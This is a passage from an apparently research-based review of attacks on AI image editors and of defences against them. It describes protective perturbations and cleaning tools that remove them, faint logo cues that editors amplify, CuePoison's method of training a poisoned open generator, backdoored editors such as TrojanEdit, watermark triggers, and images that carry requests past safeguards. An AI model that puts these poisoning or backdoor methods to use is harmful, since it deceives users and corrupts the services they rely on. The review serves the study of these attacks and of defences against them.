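A protection scheme could include the cleaning when making the perturbation, as expectation over transformation does for resizing. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with two of the schemes, and their cleaner still removed the new perturbations easily. That is discouraging, but two attempts by the people who built the attack don't show that it can't be done. MIRAGE held up somewhat better. When Nasery and colleagues adapted the same attack, GPT-Image-2 still refused to edit about 56% of the photos. Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test CaD against compression or cleaning.

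Protection that a determined abuser can remove may still deter others, since many people who type a request into a chatbot may give up if it fails. Salman and colleagues aimed to make malicious editing harder, not impossible. Hönig and colleagues counter that a protection tool can do harm if people trust it and post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Which effect is larger depends on how many abusers would bother to remove the protection, and none of these experiments measures that.

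### The photo stays the same while editors change

The owner has to choose a perturbation before posting the photo and can't change copies that other people have saved, so an abuser can wait for a better editor or cleaning tool. After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. The update doesn't protect pictures that artists had already published with older versions.

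How long a perturbation keeps working depends partly on which components developers reuse. The three FLUX.2 editors in Guo and colleagues' tests share an encoder, so photos protected using that encoder were also protected against FLUX.2-dev, whose denoising network is eight times as large as the smallest model's. A new encoder could end that protection immediately. Closed services can change without announcement. Nasery and colleagues saw MIRAGE's success against Grok fluctuate considerably between early and mid-June 2026.

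Salman and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed that developers solve it. A company would offer a tool that adds a protective perturbation to photos, then train each later editor to fail on photos that carry it. In effect, the company would plant a backdoor in its own models to protect the people in the photos. Old perturbations would then keep working on new editors, but only on those whose developers take part. An abuser could still use an open model without the backdoor or remove the perturbation before editing.

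## Can an input image make an editor add what the user did not ask for?

Yes. Researchers hid logos in pictures, most of them too faint for people to notice. When someone later asked for a related object, commercial editors made many of the logos clearly visible. The attacker did not need access to the editor or control over the instruction. A false caption might mislead some editors in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tested that on a live edit.

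### The image as a second source of instructions

Suppose a user gives an editor a photo of an empty street and types "add a car". The instruction leaves out the car's make, colour and position, so the editor fills them in, partly from the photo, which is why the new car matches the light and style of the street. But the input doesn't specify which parts of the photo the editor should only preserve and which should shape the new content.

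Words printed on the input image are the clearest example. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that such words push image-to-image models towards related content. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards built for typed requests can fail when the request is in the image.

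### From a faint logo to a brand mark

Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, used marks that are much harder to spot than printed words. They shifted every colour value inside the shape of a logo by the same small amount, which they call the strength. At strength 5, a wall colour of 200, 190 and 180 might become 205, 195 and 185 inside the logo. The attack requires no gradients and no knowledge of the editor.

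In their first test, they hid a Mercedes-Benz logo at strength 2 in generated scenes with plain backgrounds, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to add an object. The logo appeared in 45% of the edits when they asked for a car, but in only 3% when they asked for a laptop. In scenes with ordinary, textured backgrounds, the same requests for cars produced the logo only 1% of the time, which suggests that Gemini seldom puts a Mercedes logo on a car by chance.

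The larger tests used six patterns: the logos of Apple, Mercedes-Benz and McDonald's, an S-shaped Eastern dragon, a spiralling tornado, and a flat-topped mountain like Fuji. The last three test whether a cue can determine which version of a thing the editor draws, since a request for a dragon doesn't specify what kind.

Thirty volunteers looked for the patterns in the pictures before and after editing. They missed 70–88% of the cues in the unedited pictures at strength 5, depending on the pattern, and 30–67% at strength 10. Gemini drew the pattern 46.7 percentage points more often with the cues they missed at strength 5 than without a cue.

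### How a poisoned generator plants the cue

In those tests, the attacker had to alter every picture. CuePoison, the second attack by Sun and colleagues, avoids this by poisoning an open text-to-image model, which the attacker fine-tunes and publishes. A victim downloads the model, generates a picture from a harmless prompt and later gives that picture to a commercial editor. In one example, the victim asks for a plate of sushi and gets a picture with a nearly invisible McDonald's logo. When the victim asks the editor to change the setting to a sushi restaurant, the logo appears clearly in the edited picture.

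The generator trains on ordinary prompts paired with pictures that already contain the mark, so it learns to draw the mark without any trigger. A faint mark is hard to learn because it hardly affects the training error. If it shifts 2% of the pixels by 5 levels, leaving it out adds only 0.5 to the mean squared error, whereas an error of 10 levels across the whole picture adds 100. Sun and colleagues therefore start with clearly visible marks, make them fainter as training proceeds, and give extra weight to errors in the marked area. Each pattern needs its own poisoned generator.

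They report that, on average, 84.17% of the generator's pictures contained the cue (the injection rate). The pattern was visible after a related edit in an average of 48.13% of all its pictures (the end-to-end rate).

The gap exists because the editors often did not add the pattern even when a cue was present. Among pictures with a cue, the pattern appeared in 61.45% of Gemini's edits and 53.23% of GPT's, an average of about 57%. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.57 gives the end-to-end rate of 48%.

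That 48% overstates what the attacker gains, because some of the patterns also appeared without a cue, in 12.9% of Gemini's edits and 7.8% of GPT's. According to the volunteers, the cue added 39.9 points on the pictures that contained one. Over all the generator's pictures, that comes to about 34 points, assuming that failed injections had no effect. The volunteers had missed the cue before the edit in 63.66% of the successes, so only about 31% of the generated pictures had a cue that went unnoticed and then showed the pattern after editing.

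The results for GPT also depend heavily on the judge. With a hidden cue, the volunteers counted 19.7% of GPT's edits as successes, while GPT-5.1, the second judge, counted 42.5%. Their figures for Gemini were much closer, at 39.9% and 47.3%.

These rates apply only to edits related to the cue. If 5% of a victim's edits were related, then counting only those, the pattern would appear in about 2.4% of all the victim's edits. This makes CuePoison a poor way to target one person, but a popular generator could still spread a brand mark, or a particular image of a place or event, across many users' pictures.

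The cues partly survive image processing. Sun and colleagues resized pictures, took screenshots of them, or passed them through an image encoder and decoder before editing. They describe CuePoison as still effective, though results varied by process. For cues written directly into pictures, processing reduced the advantage over pictures without a cue from 49 points to 17 in the volunteers' results on Gemini.

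A flat logo can be expected to survive some blurring. Unlike the noise-like protective perturbations in the previous section, it shifts all its pixels by the same amount, so averaging neighbouring pixels leaves its interior unchanged. Adding noise might not do much to hide the logo either. Random noise of 10 levels shrinks to about 0.6 when averaged over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, far below a logo's shift of 5 levels.

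### Backdoors in the editor itself

A backdoor stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. It gives an attacker more control over the output, but the attacker also needs more control over the editor. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) traces such attacks on diffusion models to BadDiffusion, which poisoned the training data of an image generator. EvilEdit, a later attack, skips training and directly changes a few parameters in the cross-attention layers.

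Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanEdit*, planted backdoors in text-guided editors. The attacker publishes a ready-made editor and controls its training data and process. Each poisoned example has one trigger in the photo and another in the instruction, paired with a picture the attacker chose. Older methods with a trigger only in the photo succeeded 50–72% of the time, averaged over four editors, and those with a trigger only in the text succeeded 90–92%. TrojanEdit, which uses both triggers, succeeded more than 90% of the time and preserved normal editing.

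When Guo and colleagues simply combined the text and photo triggers, the editor learned mainly the text one. They claim to prove that the photo trigger's share of the learning shrinks to zero, but their proof shows only that the share stays below a constant. If the text gradients were twice as large, for example, the photo trigger could keep contributing half as much as the text trigger. Their remedy divides the text gradient by the ratio of the two sizes and multiplies the photo gradient by it, which reverses the imbalance instead of removing it. Sizes of 4 and 1 become 1 and 4. The resulting backdoor still worked.

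In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used an invisible watermark as the trigger. They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix with watermarked photos in 10% of the training examples. With the best of three watermarks, the editor returned the preset picture for 95.6% of watermarked photos and no clean ones. With the worst, it returned the picture for 55.2% of watermarked photos. The best watermark also changed the photo's latent most. Chen and colleagues suggest that owners could use such marks to prevent unauthorised edits. Salman and colleagues similarly asked developers to build protection into their editors.

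| Attack | What the attacker alters | What sets it off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanEdit | The editor | Triggers in the photo and instruction | A preset picture or style |
| Watermark backdoor | The editor | An invisible watermark | A preset picture |
| Direct cue | The input picture | A related request | The pattern on or near the new object |
| CuePoison | A separate image generator | A related request | The pattern on or near the new object |

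CuePoison still requires the attacker to control the training of a model, but one other than the editor, so inspecting the editor for a backdoor would find nothing. However, the attacker can't choose when the pattern appears, and the attack fails about half the time even on related edits.

### When a captioner describes the photo first

Some editors need a written description of the photo before they can change it. In pix2pix-zero, which Parmar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation*, introduced, the user types only a change such as "cat → dog", and BLIP writes the description. A text encoder turns this caption into a list of numbers, c, which the editor uses in three places:

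1. It works backwards from the photo to a noise pattern that would regenerate it, with c guiding each step.
2. It regenerates the photo from that noise with c and records the attention maps, which show where each word of the caption acts.
3. It denoises again with c + Δ, where Δ is the average difference between sentences about dogs and sentences about cats. A loss keeps the new attention maps close to the recorded ones, so that the layout stays the same.

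Parekh showed that attackers can force words into BLIP's captions, so an attacker might get BLIP to describe a cat on a sofa as a bus. In a toy version of c, three numbers stand for "cat", "dog" and "bus". The true caption is (1, 0, 0) and Δ, the change from cat to dog, is (−1, 1, 0), so the target is (0, 1, 0), a dog. With the false caption, (0, 0, 1), the target is (−1, 1, 1), a mixture of dog and bus. The recorded maps would also link the word "bus" to parts of the cat picture. The noise pattern still comes from the real photo, so the cat's outline would probably survive. The result would likely be a distorted dog with traces of a bus, which would be easy to notice.

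Leaving something out of the caption could do subtler damage, though the examples here are ordinary mistakes with no attacker involved. *User-friendly Image Editing with Minimal Text Input* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which BLIP failed to mention a pair of sunglasses and the edited picture lost them. It also reports that pix2pix-zero gives unwanted results when the caption omits the object the user wants to change. *Hands-off Image Editing* (2025) reports that the captions in its own pipeline sometimes miss that object too.

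It is less clear how much a wrong description would spoil an edit. According to *Source Prompt Disentangled Inversion for Boosting Image Editability with Diffusion Models* (2024), the description leaves traces in the noise pattern, which can cause artefacts or inconsistent content in the edit. But *Editable Noise Map Inversion* (2025) reports no significant difference in how well its method reconstructed photos when an empty text replaced the description. The two results are compatible, because an empty text contains no false claims and reconstructing a photo is easier than editing it. *Semantic Editing with Coupled Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) tests the question more directly by including deliberately wrong descriptions, such as a red sequinned dress for a woman in a black lace top, but its comparison relies on example pictures and hand-written descriptions.

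Nobody appears to have attacked the captioner in such a pipeline and measured the edits. In the closest experiment, captioning errors reach an image generator through its training data. Developers now use vision-language models to caption the pictures on which they train image generators. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, perturbed pictures so that these models captioned them wrongly, then trained generators on the mislabeled pictures. The attack changed the meaning of chosen prompts 94–99% of the time. In one case, a request for a cow produced sunflowers. The perturbations also fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time.

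This shows that false captions can corrupt a generator trained on them. A live edit is different because the editor also has the photo, which contradicts the caption. Image errors can also cause caption errors. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that small flaws in a filled-in region of an image can lead a captioner to name the wrong object.

### Models that both describe and edit

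Newer models can describe and edit pictures without passing a written caption between two systems. BAGEL, an open model of this kind, encodes a photo twice, as Qwen-Image-Edit does. Its understanding encoder extracts what the photo shows, and a second encoder keeps the detail needed to redraw it. A single language model then processes both sets of features.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield*, tested whether disturbing one encoder is enough to protect photos of faces. Every perturbation could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. For an instruction to make the person smile and hold a book with "BAGEL" on its cover, the results included:

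| Perturbation | Encoder disturbed | Requirements met | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0.48 |
| VeAttack | Understanding | 98.5% | 0.29 |
| PhotoGuard | Redrawing | 79.8% | 0.20 |
| Mist | Redrawing | 64.3% | 0.19 |
| Tan and colleagues | Both | 0% | 0.00 |

Disturbing the understanding encoder barely affected whether BAGEL carried out the instruction, although the face became less recognisable. The successful method moves both sets of features away from their normal values and also makes them disagree with each other. It measures agreement by

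CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two sets of features after centring, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 when both sets relate the regions of the photo to one another in the same way, and 0 when they have nothing in common. Without this term, BAGEL still met 43.7% of the requirements.

The same perturbations made BAGEL describe protected photos as, for example, a "toy dinosaur" or a "patterned surface". They also damaged the features BAGEL uses to redraw the photo, so the false description may not be what ruined the edit. VeAttack's result suggests that disrupting image understanding alone isn't enough to stop an edit.

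BAGEL also has a mode in which it reasons in words before editing, so a false description could pass directly into the edit. In a test of that mode with another instruction, edits of protected photos again met none of the requirements. But the perturbation broke almost all such edits even without the reasoning, so the test doesn't show that false words caused the failure. The attack also had no target. Making BAGEL misdescribe a photo in a chosen way and then add a matching object would be much harder, and Tan and colleagues didn't attempt it.

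### Defences tested on editors

Hou and colleagues tested a self-check on Qwen-Image-Edit. Before editing, the system prompts the editor's own vision-language model to judge whether the edited picture would be safe. This adds almost no computation because that model has already processed the input. The check cut the success rate of harmful requests carried by images from 100% to 66.9%, with results ranging from 8.1% in the best category of request to 100% in the worst. The starting rate was high partly because the open version of the editor had no safeguard that could refuse. Because the check looks for harmful requests, it would be unlikely to stop a car logo.

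Cleaning the input is harder for an editor than for a captioner, because a captioning service can caption a blurred copy of the photo and then discard it, but an editor has to return the user's picture. Against the best watermark backdoor of Chen and colleagues, rotation cut the success rate from 95.6% to 1.9%, cropping and resizing to 19.7%, and blur to 20.1%. JPEG compression, which removes much less detail, left it at 85.1%. But against the perturbations of Tan and colleagues, JPEG compression worked better than blur. BAGEL met 70.8% of the requirements again after compression but only 11.8% after blurring, so a service can't assume that one cleaning step will handle both attacks.

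In a pipeline with a captioner, the service can clean only the captioner's copy of the image. Wu and colleagues found that simple transformations disrupted most of their perturbations, but an attacker who planned for these defenses could get around them. Purification with a diffusion model worked better but lowered the quality of the captions, which matters if the editor relies on them to preserve details.

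Kim and colleagues reduce the editor's dependence on the captioner by inserting the user's own word for the object into the caption. They then use CLIP to choose the version of the caption that best matches the photo. Their edits stayed closer to the original photo than pix2pix-zero's (an LPIPS distance of 0.25 versus 0.37) but matched the requested text less well. They designed the method for ordinary captioning mistakes, and a perturbation that fooled both BLIP and CLIP could defeat it.

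A user could try to counter hidden cues by specifying the details that a cue would otherwise determine, for example by asking for "a plain white van with no logo". This is easy to do, but nobody appears to have measured whether it works, and the user has to guess which detail an attacker has chosen.
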